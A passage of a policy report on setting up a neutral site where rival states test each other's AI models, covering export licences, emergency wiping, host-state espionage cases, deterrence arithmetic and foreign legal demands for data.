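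Another part of the rule applies in every country. It requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American measure of a chip's computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts that at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rack above has 32, about 4% of that number, so the site would be well below the threshold even if all its computing went to China.

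Exporters must ask a foreign data centre who its customers are, and if it cannot or will not answer adequately, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use. Even with a tiny rack, a site whose rules forbid it to discuss its sessions could fail this check. The rules should let it disclose the number of chips, its two member states and the share of computing each one uses, since none of this reveals anything about a test.

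An older control, which BIS restated in the preamble to the new rule, poses a more awkward problem. A licence is necessary when the chips are "for an entity" headquartered in China, and Holland & Knight reports that BIS reads this to include a Chinese entity that buys them directly or indirectly, or that remotely uses more than 50% of a data centre's computing. The site's rack might therefore need a licence if China paid half the price. If the two states tested equal numbers of models, China's share of the computing might also come close to half. It is unclear whether inspectors working inside the building count as remote users. The United States could buy the servers and donate them, which would deal with the purchase but not the share of use. A and B should therefore ask BIS for a written ruling on both.

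If a licence is needed, approval is possible but not assured, because BIS will review applications under the new data-centre control case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved exports of certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to the same kind of review. The rules could change again. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear legal authority for everything in the November rule, since Congress has not passed the bill that would have extended the agency's powers to remote access. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, and a comment asking it to exempt jointly run evaluation sites would be an easy first step. WilmerHale also notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent has been describing the AI talks with China in public, so the officials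 who could grant an exemption may be close to those who would negotiate the site.

Weights are legally simpler to move, but politically harder. The November rule removed the category that would have controlled exports of model weights, so the United States no longer has a general licence requirement for them. But Washington can restrict a particular model very quickly. In June 2026 a Commerce Department directive, which Anthropic disclosed on 12 June, barred foreigners from the company's Mythos and Claude Fable 5 models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls this the first known use of export control powers of its kind. Anthropic took the models offline for all its customers, which ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported within a day. Access began to return on 1 July, after Commerce lifted the controls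 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

The government's concern was a possible way around the safeguards on some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the issue narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. A neutral site would face the same problem more severely, because the models China most wants to test are those with dangerous abilities, which Washington has the most reason to keep away from foreigners.

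### Beijing's controls and the power to block

China also controls exports of technology and data, and it can apply its rules to companies that have moved abroad, as it did in the Manus case. If a Chinese developer sent its weights to a neutral site in Geneva, they might still be subject to Chinese rules. The developer would need its government's clearance before sending them, and a clear statement that they could be returned or destroyed.

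The Chinese test questions belong to the state, so approval to move them would probably come from a security agency instead of a trade office. That agency may judge the risk differently from the diplomats who agreed to the test.

The table shows whose permission each item needs when the rivals are the United States and China.

| What crosses the border | Host state | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
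| American accelerators | Customs release | Licence for Singapore; for Switzerland or Austria, possibly if China counts as buyer or main user | None |
| An American model's weights | Customs release, or a sealed bag | No general licence, but the government can restrict a model by directive | None |
| A Chinese model's weights | Customs release, or a sealed bag | None | Clearance to export |
| China's test questions | Customs release, or a sealed bag | None | Clearance from the agency that owns them |
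| Staff | Visas | Permission for its own officials to go | Permission for its own officials to go |

A session testing an American model could therefore need seven approvals, one each for the chips, the weights, the questions, the visas and the customs release, and one for each rival's travelling staff. If each has a 95% chance of arriving on time, independently of the others, the chance that all seven do is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. A rival that wants to stop a session can withhold one approval and blame an overworked licensing office, and nobody can easily tell a refusal from a delay.

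The United States has more power than China to block these tests. China can block tests of its own models by keeping the weights at home, and tests of American models by keeping its questions and inspectors at home. The United States can do the equivalent, and it also controls the accelerators for tests of both sides' models. Beijing might therefore ask to use Chinese accelerators when American models are tested, but Washington would be unlikely to load its best model onto chips designed by a Chinese company.

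Buying the whole rack once and keeping it on site would reduce this imbalance, since a later refusal would affect only spare parts. But the machines would need guards between sessions, and American controls would still apply to the chips after export. WilmerHale says the new data-centre control imposes duties on anyone who possesses the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it, and that BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a new transfer needing authorisation. BIS can also tell individual companies by letter that they need a licence for specified items, so the supplier of a replacement part could receive such a letter in the week before a test.

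A and B could write the licences into the treaty that founds the Site operator. Before the site opened, each would issue a licence for a named list of equipment, people and kinds of data, valid for the whole term of the agreement. If either state withheld a permission for more than, say, 14 days, the delay would count under the treaty as a refusal of the test. A government determined to keep its model at home could still do so, but it would be harder to disguise a refusal as a paperwork delay, and the other side would have an agreed basis for responding.

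### Getting out

Leaving is simpler than arriving in one respect, because the originals are still in A and B and nothing secret on site needs to be saved. In an emergency the operator should destroy the copies, get the people out, and treat the machines as replaceable. Eight accelerators at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $240,000, far less than a leading model is worth.

The chance that any weights are on site when a crisis begins is also limited. With 20 three-day sessions a year, they would be there for 60 days, or about 16% of the year. The chance should be lower than that if A and B postpone sessions when tensions rise.

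The founding treaty should specify who can order what. Either rival should be able to order the destruction of weights and test questions without asking the other, because a state that suspects a break-in has no time to negotiate. Moving a machine that still contains storage should require approval from senior officers of both states, because a state that took it away could search it for the other's secrets. The operator's director should be able to order people to evacuate the building, and each state should always be free to withdraw its own people.

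A possible timetable, which A and B would need to rehearse with the actual equipment, is:

1. **Within one minute,** a duty officer from A or B destroys the encryption keys and cuts the power to the servers, whose memory soon loses its contents.
2. **Within two hours,** guards from both states remove and crush the drives and the accelerators, which also have small permanent memories of their own. Each side films the work.
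3. **Within a day,** all staff who are not needed to guard the building leave the country.
4. **Within 72 hours,** the remaining people and equipment leave under the exit clause proposed for the host agreement.

Different events allow different amounts of warning.

| Event | Likely warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Host announces sanctions on B | Days or weeks | Finish or cancel the session, then move to a backup site |
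| Host withdraws its consent | Hours to months | Destroy the copies at once, then use the exit clause and arbitration |
| Host goes to war with another state | Hours or days | Destroy the copies and evacuate |
| A and B go to war | Possibly none | Either state destroys the copies; both withdraw their staff |
| Host's police force their way in | None | Automatic wipe |

If the host joined American sanctions against China, money and supplies might be the first problems. Both Vienna agreements let the organisation hold and transfer funds free of financial controls, which should protect the operator's own account. They offer less protection to a Chinese bank that the host has cut off, or to a foreign supplier that is afraid to trade with the site. China should therefore pay its share of each year's costs in advance. The operator should own the servers, because property registered in China's name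 would be easier to freeze.

**Withdrawal of consent.** Austria cannot simply end its agreement with the IAEA. Even if the agency moved its headquarters elsewhere, the clauses needed to close the old one in an orderly way and dispose of its property would stay in force. Despite such protections, a host government that wanted an evaluation site gone could refuse to renew visas or allow the road to the building to be closed for repairs. A and B should destroy the copies of the weights without waiting for an arbitrator, since they can bring new ones if they win the arbitration.

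The CTBTO agreement gives officials and their families the same help with repatriation in an international crisis as diplomats of comparable rank. For equipment, it only obliges Austria to let machines leave, not to provide a truck or reopen an airport. The rack fits in one van, so the operator should keep a van at the site and have agreed routes to two different borders in case of war.

Evacuating the chips can itself require an export licence. Under BIS's rule, sending the accelerators from Vienna to a backup site in Singapore would be a re-export that requires American permission, while Geneva would not be a problem as a destination. China would also need a licence to take them home. A and B should therefore choose the backup host at the start and clear the move in advance.

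The host has its own reason to want the chips removed or destroyed. BIS intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists import restrictions and a lower status under American export controls among the possible consequences. If abandoned accelerators later turned up in a Chinese laboratory, the host could lose far more than it had gained from the site.

Under both Vienna agreements, a temporary transfer to another place does not move the organisation's seat unless the organisation expressly decides that it does. The operator could hold its next session in the backup country and keep its rights in the first country until the crisis passed, but only if the backup country had already signed a host agreement.

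## Keeping the host and outside spies out

Once the rack is running in Vienna or Geneva, guards from A and B watch the room, but the host state still runs the streets, the power company and the police. A and B must keep the host's security service out of the site while depending on it to catch spies from other countries, who can reach the site through the host's territory.

### What only the host controls

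**Construction.** Construction gives the host its best opportunity to spy, because it happens before the guards arrive. A host that arranges the building work, as Austria did for the CTBTO, could hide a microphone or another sensor in a wall and use it for as long as the site existed. Besides paying for the work and supervising it, A and B could build a free-standing room inside the existing one, raised off the floor so that inspectors can walk around it and look underneath. They could also buy the wall panels from ordinary suppliers and cut some of them open. If three of 20 panels contain hidden devices and the inspectors open five at random, they have about a 60% chance of finding at least one. If only one panel has a device, the chance is 25%. Neither precaution deals with devices in the old walls or the ground underneath, which could still pick up sound or a strong signal.

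**Neighbouring buildings.** The Vienna agreements protect a site only up to its boundary. Unless A and B obtain the ban on outside surveillance suggested for the host agreement, the host is largely free to spy from neighbouring buildings. It could record who arrives and when, listen for radio traffic, and perhaps pick up the electromagnetic leakage that computers give off. A and B can make this harder by having no wireless network, leaving phones at the gate, lining the inner room with metal and keeping it away from the outer walls. These measures don't protect inspectors in hotels and restaurants, where talking about work would reveal more than most antennas could collect.

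The host promises to keep the electricity on, but it also meters the supply, and detailed readings show when the machine is working and how hard. Telephone records show whom the staff call, even if the calls are encrypted. The host could also try to make the machine malfunction by tampering with its power or cooling.

Running each test on batteries would remove most of the information the host could get from the electricity meter. A server that draws 10 kilowatts, plus a third more for cooling, uses about 147 kilowatt-hours in an 11-hour test, roughly what two large electric cars can store. The operator could charge the batteries slowly between sessions and disconnect the building from the grid before each test. The telephone line needs to carry only the attestation messages, the keys and the verdict, so it can be off for most of the session. The host would still know roughly when each test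 took place, and it could delay the next one by cutting the power supply.

**Local staff.** Locally hired workers on hourly pay, who do not count as officials under the Vienna agreements, are subject to the host's tax office, police and courts. A cleaner could describe the rooms and the guards' habits or leave a small device behind. A and B can keep local workers out of the inner building and send their own people to clean it and repair the air conditioning. Local firms would then only cut the grass and deliver food, with an escort from each rival.

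The guards and inspectors are harder to shield, because they have landlords and doctors in the host's city. Foreign services can also hire people very cheaply for small jobs. Vindobona's *No More “Island of Spies”* describes "disposable agents" recruited over social media, often without being told who they work for, and puts the price of a drone photograph at about 100 euros.

Guarding the boundary gives the host's police a legitimate reason to stand at the fence all night with a camera and to know the name of everyone who goes in. The two rival states can withhold the guard rota and the test schedule, but they still need the police, because only the police have the power to stop a suspicious car in the next street.

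An individual officer might also sell information that the government would never have disclosed. Vindobona's *Is the End of Vienna as a “Spy Haven” in Sight?* reports that prosecutors in Vienna have charged Egisto Ott, a former official of Austria's now-defunct domestic intelligence agency, the BVT, with offences including abuse of office, bribery and spying for Russia. Whether or not he is convicted, the officers who protect a test site would be obvious targets for recruitment by another state.

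**Emergency entry.** A false fire alarm could give the host's people a few minutes beside a server. They would learn very little if the operator destroyed the encryption keys before opening the door and followed the escort rules suggested for the host agreement, but the alarm could still ruin the session. A host that ruined one session a year could plausibly blame a faulty detector, so the agreement should count false alarms and let A and B move elsewhere after, say, the third.

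Before any weights arrive, A and B could each send a team to attack a mock-up of the site, one posing as the builders and the other as the neighbours. Cankaya points out that a real attacker can rehearse in secret on a replica and will then use only the methods that worked.

### The record of other protected premises

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty banning them, is a useful case because its headquarters in The Hague are protected and its work makes enemies. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague* describes what happened there in April 2018. Four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, landed in Amsterdam on 10 April with diplomatic passports, and a Russian embassy assistant accompanied them through the airport. Dutch military intelligence noticed them the next day,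 helped by information from a foreign partner.

On 13 April the four parked a hired car in a Marriott hotel car park next to the OPCW building. The boot held equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks and capturing log-in details, with the antenna hidden under a jacket. Dutch officers stopped them that afternoon and escorted them out of the country the same day. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, later called the visit a "routine trip" and a misunderstanding, as DW's *Russia denies Dutch OPCW hacking claims* reported.

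The host protected the organisation in this case, and the minister called this a host country's responsibility. A host might not protect an AI site used by rival states as well. The Netherlands belongs to NATO, so stopping Russian officers also served its own interests. A host that caught four officers from its largest trading partner might be tempted to send them home and tell nobody. Even the Dutch made the details public only in October, when American prosecutors were about to announce charges. A would want to know about an attempt before its next session, so the agreement should require the host to tell A and B of any attempt within a day, even if it does not yet know who was responsible.

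The men had planned another operation. According to the Dutch account, they had train tickets to Switzerland for 17 April, pictures of Russian diplomatic buildings in Geneva and Bern, and a laptop that one of them had used to look up a laboratory in Spiez, near Bern, one of those the OPCW uses to analyse samples. Swiss intelligence confirmed that it had worked on the case with its Dutch and British partners (SWI swissinfo.ch's *Russian agents ‘tried to spy on Swiss chemicals lab’*). According to blog.cyberwar.nl, the laboratory had also faced hacking attempts earlier that year, which its spokesperson said it had fended off without losing data.

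Yet a confidential result from Spiez seems to have reached Moscow. The OPCW was helping Britain investigate the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in Salisbury on 4 March 2018, and had sent samples to four laboratories, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. On 14 April, the day after the expulsions from the Netherlands, Lavrov said he had confidential information from Spiez that the samples contained BZ, a chemical agent he said was in Western arsenals. Four days later the OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, explained that a precursor of BZ had been in a control sample, according to PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*. Control samples have contents known to the sender and are used to check a laboratory's accuracy.

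Nobody has publicly established how Lavrov obtained the report. The four officers cannot have got it on their planned trip to Switzerland, because they never went. Switzerland helped protect the laboratory against the known operation, but the report could have leaked from somewhere else in the chain.

The dispute also shows the risk of secrecy after a test. When journalists asked the laboratory about Lavrov's claim, its head of communication said his OPCW contract barred him from confirming or denying anything (Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018)). At a test site, B could announce that A's model had failed and quote a few damaging answers out of context, while the operator's staff were bound to silence. The founding treaty could let the operator publish the signed verdict as soon as either rival makes a public claim about it. It also helps if the enclave releases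 only a single score, because then nobody has a confusing laboratory report to leak.

In 2015 Iran and six powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany) were negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme, mostly in Swiss and Austrian hotels. That June the Russian security company Kaspersky announced that it had found spying software, which it named Duqu 2.0, in its own network. Kaspersky's *The Mystery of Duqu 2.0* linked some other infections from 2014 and 2015 to venues for the talks. The company had tested thousands of hotels and found the software in only three, all of which had hosted the negotiations, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Spy Virus Linked to Israel Targeted Hotels Used for Iran Nuclear Talks* (2015). The software had arrived before the delegations did. Current and former American officials told the newspaper that they believed Duqu was an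 Israeli tool. Israel's deputy defence minister denied his country's involvement, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2015).

*Hackerangriff auf die Iran-Gespräche* (Hübner 2015), a question put to the interior minister in the Austrian parliament, quotes a report in the newspaper Die Presse that Duqu probably also gave its users access to security cameras, telephones, wireless networks, the alarm system and the microphones in the lifts. A and B should assume that every ordinary system in a rented building could serve as a listening device. At a test site they would have to remove these systems or install their own, and it would be safest to keep the cameras off any outside network.

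Switzerland and Austria both investigated suspected spying on the Iran nuclear talks they hosted. Swiss prosecutors opened a case in May 2015 after a tip from Swiss intelligence, searched a hotel and seized computers. They found that spying software had infected many of the hotel's computers, but their statement did not call it Duqu. A source told SWI swissinfo.ch that the hotel was the President Wilson in Geneva (*Swiss halt inquiry into political espionage case*). The prosecutors closed the case in November 2016 because they could not tell who was responsible (The Local's *Malware used to spy on Iran talks in Geneva* (2016)). Austria's interior ministry confirmed in June 2015 that it was investigating the Palais Coburg, the Vienna hotel where many rounds took place (The Local's *Austria investigates spying during Iran talks* (2015)). Iran asked both governments to share their findings (Al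 Arabiya's *Iran asks Austria to secure nuclear talks against spying* (2015)), but no Austrian finding seems to have become public.

Switzerland failed to protect the Geneva hotel from spying, and Austria may have failed in Vienna. Neither government was accused of the spying. The hotels were commercial buildings without inviolability or guards from both sides, so these cases are weak evidence of how well a jointly guarded room would resist spies. But inviolability would have blocked the search on which the Swiss inquiry depended, and A and B would probably not hand over a server that had held model weights. They therefore need a joint forensic team with equal numbers from each state, and should agree beforehand on what it may tell the host.

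The choice of builder matters as well as the choice of host. In January 2018 Le Monde reported allegations that computers in the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China had paid for and built, had been sending data to Shanghai every night. China denied this. Ethiopia, the host country, was not the suspect. If a company from A or B built the test site, the other state would worry about similar spying. Both would worry if the builder came from a third state with ambitions in AI.

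None of the four cases involves a government caught spying on an organisation it was hosting. This is weak evidence that hosts behave well, because a host is best placed to spy without leaving a trace. Kaspersky, a security company, found Duqu only because the attackers had also broken into its own computers.

### Austria's espionage law

The four officers expelled from The Hague went home, but a spy without diplomatic status can go to prison if the host's law covers the offence. Austrian law has not clearly covered spying on international organisations. Under section 256 of the criminal code, anyone who sets up, runs or supports a secret intelligence service to the detriment of the Republic of Austria faces six months to five years in prison (JUSLINE's *§ 256 StGB Geheimer Nachrichtendienst zum Nachteil Österreichs* (2025)). An agent who spied on the IAEA in Vienna could be convicted under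 this section only if prosecutors proved harm to Austria itself.

After the Ott investigation, the previous government planned a reform to close the gap but could not agree on one, and settled for a decree telling prosecutors to pursue spying that was not directly aimed at Austria. Kurier's *Justizministerium plant strengere Regeln gegen Spionage* reports both this and the wording of a justice ministry draft dated 9 March 2026, which would punish anyone who spies for a secret intelligence service against an EU body or an intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Austria.

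Austria's three governing parties agreed to reform the country's espionage laws on 11 November 2026, according to a Social Democratic statement issued that day (SPÖ-Parlamentsklub, *SPÖ-Köllner*, 2026). Spying on international organisations would carry up to five years in prison, and the maximum for spying on Austria would rise from five years to ten. Recruiting an agent or agreeing to be one would become an offence. Sentences would also rise for damaging data or disrupting computer systems on behalf of a foreign service.

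The plan still has to pass the legislature, according to Heute's *Kommt ganz sicher nicht*. The Greens called the protection of international organisations long overdue. According to trend's *Spionagegesetz*, the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ) warned that the law could threaten free speech and journalism, and complained that the government had published no draft for consultation.

If the final text follows the March draft, it would help A and B but leave two doubts. The organisation must have its seat in Austria, so an operator based in Geneva that moved one session to Vienna during a crisis might not qualify. The spying must also harm the organisation, and someone who copied A's weights could argue that this harmed only A, because the operator was just holding the weights. A and B should ask for a sentence in the host agreement saying that theft of anything the operator holds counts as harm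 to the operator.

The March draft may also offer a way around both problems, because it would define harm to Austria to include acts that merely endanger its reputation or security. A high-profile theft from a site in Vienna would surely damage the city's reputation as a seat of international organisations, so prosecutors might be able to treat it as spying on Austria, which carries the higher maximum sentence.

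Diplomats are largely immune from criminal prosecution, so the usual penalty is expulsion. According to the magazine trend, Austria has expelled eight Russian diplomats and refused 63 visas since the present coalition took office, and three antenna installations have disappeared from the roof of the Russian embassy. The law protects least against the host itself, because Austrian prosecutors would have to bring a case against Austrian officials for something their own government may have ordered.

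### When fear of being caught is enough

A state that wants to keep its good name behaves differently from a burglar who will never come back. Cankaya builds his design around a covert adversary, an attacker who cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. He takes the idea from *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such an attacker is deterred when

p × C > G,

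where p is the probability of detection, C is the cost of getting caught and G is the gain from cheating. An attacker who does not care about exposure can try again and again until something works, but a covert one loses as soon as it fails once. The defender can therefore get by with several imperfect checks instead of a perfect wall.

Suppose a host would gain 1 unit by cheating and lose 10 if it were caught. Cheating is worthwhile if the chance of detection is below 10%. If the guards and sensors have only a 5% chance of catching an attempt in any one session, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units, which is less than the gain, so the host is better off cheating.

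Now suppose the host must cheat in each of 20 sessions to get the same gain, and that detection in each session is independent of the others. The chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The expected penalty rises to 6.4, more than six times the gain, without any improvement in the guards.

| Chance of detection in one session | Expected penalty for cheating once | Chance of detection over 20 sessions | Expected penalty for cheating 20 times |
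|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.05 | 9.5% | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 18% | 1.8 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 64% | 6.4 |
| 10% | 1 | 88% | 8.8 |

Falsifying test results is often like the repeated case. If a host wanted to help A's developer keep a dangerous line of models on the market, one forged pass would help little, because the next version would need another test. The gain of 1 comes from a year of forged passes, or 0.05 per session, while each forgery carries an expected penalty of 0.5, so even the first is not worthwhile. A detection rate just over 0.5% per session would be enough to make the year's expected penalty exceed the gain.

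Stealing the weights takes only one successful session. The thief gets the whole gain at once and keeps the copy even if someone discovers the theft later. Scheduling 20 sessions does not raise the thief's risk of being caught, because the thief can behave honestly in the other 19. With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 20 times the gain to deter theft. If A's weights were worth $1 billion to the host, the deposit would have to exceed $20 billion, and no host would post that much. If the gain is larger than the penalty, even certain detection does not deter theft.

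However, repetition strengthens deterrence only when each forgery is worth little by itself. If a single forged pass were worth a full unit, perhaps because it let A release a model just before a crisis, it would be as tempting as a theft. If each of the 20 forgeries were worth a full unit, a host that stopped only when caught could expect to gain about 12.8 units and lose 6.4.

The 64% figure is also probably too high because it assumes that each session gives an independent chance of detection. If the host has rehearsed on a replica and found a method that the sensors cannot detect, it will work in the second session as well as in the first. In the extreme case, there is a 5% chance that the equipment can detect the method at all, and the chance of catching the host is still 5% after 20 sessions. A and B can restore some independence by changing the checks between sessions without telling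 the host. They might move the sensors, open a randomly chosen machine, or bring in different inspectors.

Detection also has to lead to a penalty. In Geneva, investigators found the spying software, but nobody was punished. If A and B could identify the culprit in only half the cases they detected, the chance of a penalty would fall from 5% to 2.5% a session, which comes to about 40% over 20 sessions. The expected penalty would then be 4 for the year of forgeries, still enough to deter them, but only 0.25 for a single theft. The penalty may also be smaller than the model assumes. The Russian officers in The Hague lost their equipment and anonymity, and Moscow called the incident a misunderstanding.

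False alarms make it harder to punish anyone. Suppose the host cheats in 2% of sessions, and the sensors catch 5% of the cheating but give false alarms in 1% of honest sessions. Then 100,000 sessions would produce 100 real detections and 980 false alarms, so about one alarm in eleven would be real. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the parties treated every fault as a violation, and that a cheater could pass off violations as malfunctions if they excused every fault. He wants the parties to test the system beforehand to learn its usual faults, and to agree on an investigation that discloses more at each step until it determines whether the cause was error or malice.

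The risk of exposure may not deter some attackers. Breaking into a security company almost guarantees exposure, and Kaspersky concluded that the people behind Duqu were either very confident of staying hidden or did not much care. A state that expected war with A next month would care even less about its reputation.

A and B should therefore treat the two risks differently. For falsified results, random checks and a written penalty may be enough. One possible check is modelled on the OPCW's control samples. In one session out of 20, chosen at random, the two states could secretly test an openly available model whose score they both already know. A host that altered every result would have a 5% chance of being caught in each session, however skilled it was with hardware. The check fails if the host is working for A, because A knows when its own model is being tested and could tell the host.

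For the weights, they have to rely mainly on preventing access. A can also reduce what a thief would gain by bringing a model it is about to release, since a copy loses value once competitors have something as good. It could make tiny changes to the weights of the copy it takes abroad, so that a stolen version found later could be traced to the site. But B would then be testing a model slightly different from the one in use, and the check that both have the same fingerprint would fail unless A and B had agreed on the changes in advance.

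## Court orders and secret legal demands

Deterrence does little against legal compulsion, a binding order that forces a person or company to hand over data or give access. An official who serves a valid order on the test site's telephone company has much less to fear from exposure than a state that hides a microphone in the wall, because she has broken no law and may be able to forbid the company to tell anyone. Such an order could come from the host's courts or intelligence service, or from a foreign authority that asks the host for help. A or B could also serve one on a company that supplies the site, or on one person who works there.

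### What the host can demand

The operator's inviolability and immunity protect its own records from the host's courts and police, but not the records of outside companies. The telephone company, the hotel where B's inspectors stay and the firm that delivers diesel for the generator each hold some data about the site.

Switzerland's intelligence service may search traffic on cables that cross the border, which could include the message carrying A's key to the enclave. Article 40 of the *Federal Act on the Intelligence Service* (2015) requires authorisation from the Federal Administrative Court and clearance from the defence minister, who must first consult the foreign and justice ministers. The application lists the categories of search terms and the network operators that must supply the signals. The act limits an authorisation to six months and each extension to three.

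The test site's staff would not see such an order, because it goes to the telecoms company. The host agreement's ban on interception would still bind the intelligence service, but somebody would have to set up the search to skip the site's lines. The duty to consult the foreign minister helps, since the foreign ministry would know the host agreement best. A and B could ask the ministry to check every application against a list of those lines. Encryption would hide the content of the site's messages, but not their timing or size.

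The law may change, because on 19 November 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the Swiss intelligence service's radio and cable surveillance, in its current form, violates the Swiss constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. According to the court's *Press release regarding judgment A-6444/2020* (2025), lawmakers have the chance to fix the act in a revision already under way, so heise online's headline, *Court Halts Mass Surveillance of Swiss Intelligence Service*, overstates the ruling. Digitale Gesellschaft's *Die Funk- und Kabelaufklärung lässt sich nicht grundrechtskonform ausgestalten* (2026) argues that no revision could make the surveillance lawful and that the government should end it. Since nobody knows which articles of the act will survive, the host agreement should ban interception by any method instead of listing exceptions to the current act.

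Austria's parliament voted in July 2025 to let the domestic intelligence service, with a court's approval, read encrypted messages by secretly installing software on a suspect's device. Immunity should prevent the service from doing this to an official's phone, but it would not protect the phone of an Austrian friend or driver, which holds the same conversations.

Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code gives police the most direct powers over decryption keys. Section 39 lets them access computers that they connect with an offence, and section 40 lets them demand decryption information from anyone who has it, if the Public Prosecutor authorises this. Refusing is a crime. If the site's premises were inviolable, police could not reach its machines, but they could still serve the demand on a locally hired technician who knew a password, at the technician's home.

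### Requests from another country

If American prosecutors wanted the site's logs for a bribery case, they could ask Austria for them under a legal-assistance treaty. An Austrian court would use its ordinary powers on the Americans' behalf. The site's immunity also blocks such a request, because Austria cannot lawfully seize for another state what it may not seize for itself. The operator could waive its immunity, so the founding treaty should require both A and B to consent to any waiver.

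Legal assistance is slow, and the EU now has a faster system that partly bypasses the host state. Under its e-evidence regulation, which took effect on 18 August 2026, a judge or prosecutor in one member state can send an order directly to a communications or storage provider in another. The provider normally has ten days to hand over the data, or eight hours in an emergency. For more sensitive kinds of data, the provider's own state usually gets notice and can refuse on several grounds, including immunity.

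That safeguard depends on someone in the Austrian justice ministry noticing that an account belongs to a protected organisation. In an emergency, the provider may send the data before anyone notices. The operator could give the ministry a list of its accounts and telephone numbers, but the list would also help anyone in the ministry who wanted to spy on the site. Choosing a host outside the EU does not avoid the problem, because the regulation also covers foreign companies that offer services in the EU. If a site in Geneva used a popular Swiss email provider, a prosecutor in Paris could potentially obtain its messages.

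Neither a court order nor a secret legal demand can extract model weights or test questions from a machine that no outside company runs. Either could still expose related records, such as emails about the schedule, travel bookings and backups.

### Orders to the companies that supply the site

The host agreement binds the host and no other state. If A orders one of its own companies to copy a file in Geneva, Swiss promises of immunity are not a defence in A's courts.

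The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud providers under American jurisdiction to produce data that they possess or control, wherever they store it. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law is worded more broadly, requiring organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work and to protect its secrets. Chinese officials deny that the law makes companies spy abroad, but a company that received such a demand could not publish it as evidence to the contrary.

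These laws cover a large share of the world's data centres. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. They estimated that American companies operate 18% of the projects, which account for 48% of the total investment value, and Chinese companies operate 8%, which account for 5%. The figures are rough because the data stop in late 2024 and about half the projects had no identifiable operator. They also caution that a legal claim gives a government real control only if it can enforce the claim or the company cooperates. Still, A and B should find out who runs a building before renting space in it.

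Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States for intelligence rather than criminal investigations, without a warrant for each person. The agencies can compel communications companies to help. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of those companies to include many businesses that merely have access to equipment that carries messages. A Chinese inspector in Vienna who uses an American email service would be an obvious target.

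Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but this has changed little so far. A court authorises the collection for a year at a time, and companies must comply until that authorisation runs out (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The current authorisation ends on 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* In April the House of Representatives voted 235 to 191 for a version of the law lasting until 2029, but in June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, though he worried that companies might start refusing to comply (Banner and Backbone).

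Democrats take control of Congress in January and would probably attach stricter conditions to any renewal of the warrantless surveillance power, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). China should expect little benefit from those conditions, because they concern searches for information about Americans. Outsiders also cannot fully know how the agencies use the power. A critical commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, complains that a surveillance court ruling on the agencies' search tools is still unpublished.

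### Moving the data, losing the service

SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, is the classic case of moving data to escape an order. It used to keep copies of its messages at one centre in the Netherlands and another in the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the American centre and searched the data for terrorist financing. Newspapers revealed the secret arrangement in 2006.

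SWIFT then set up a centre in Switzerland, so that messages within Europe no longer needed a copy on American soil. From the end of 2009 the subpoenas no longer covered that traffic, and Washington negotiated for access instead. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement with the EU in February 2010, but a second took effect that August, under which the EU police agency Europol checks each American request. Moving the data was a real gain because it replaced a secret order with a public procedure that Europeans could vote on, though the Treasury still received data.

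The same move would achieve less today, because the CLOUD Act applies to whoever controls the data. Weights on an American cloud company's server in Zurich are no safer from an American order than weights in Virginia. A and B would therefore do better to own the server and leave nothing with a provider.

A government can also order a company to stop serving someone. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and similar offences, has a host agreement with the Netherlands. On 6 February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions over the court's attempts to prosecute Americans and citizens of allies such as Israel, and the US Treasury put the prosecutor, Karim Khan, on its sanctions list. *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025), an Associated Press article published in May, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email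 address, according to court staff, and that he had moved to a Swiss provider.

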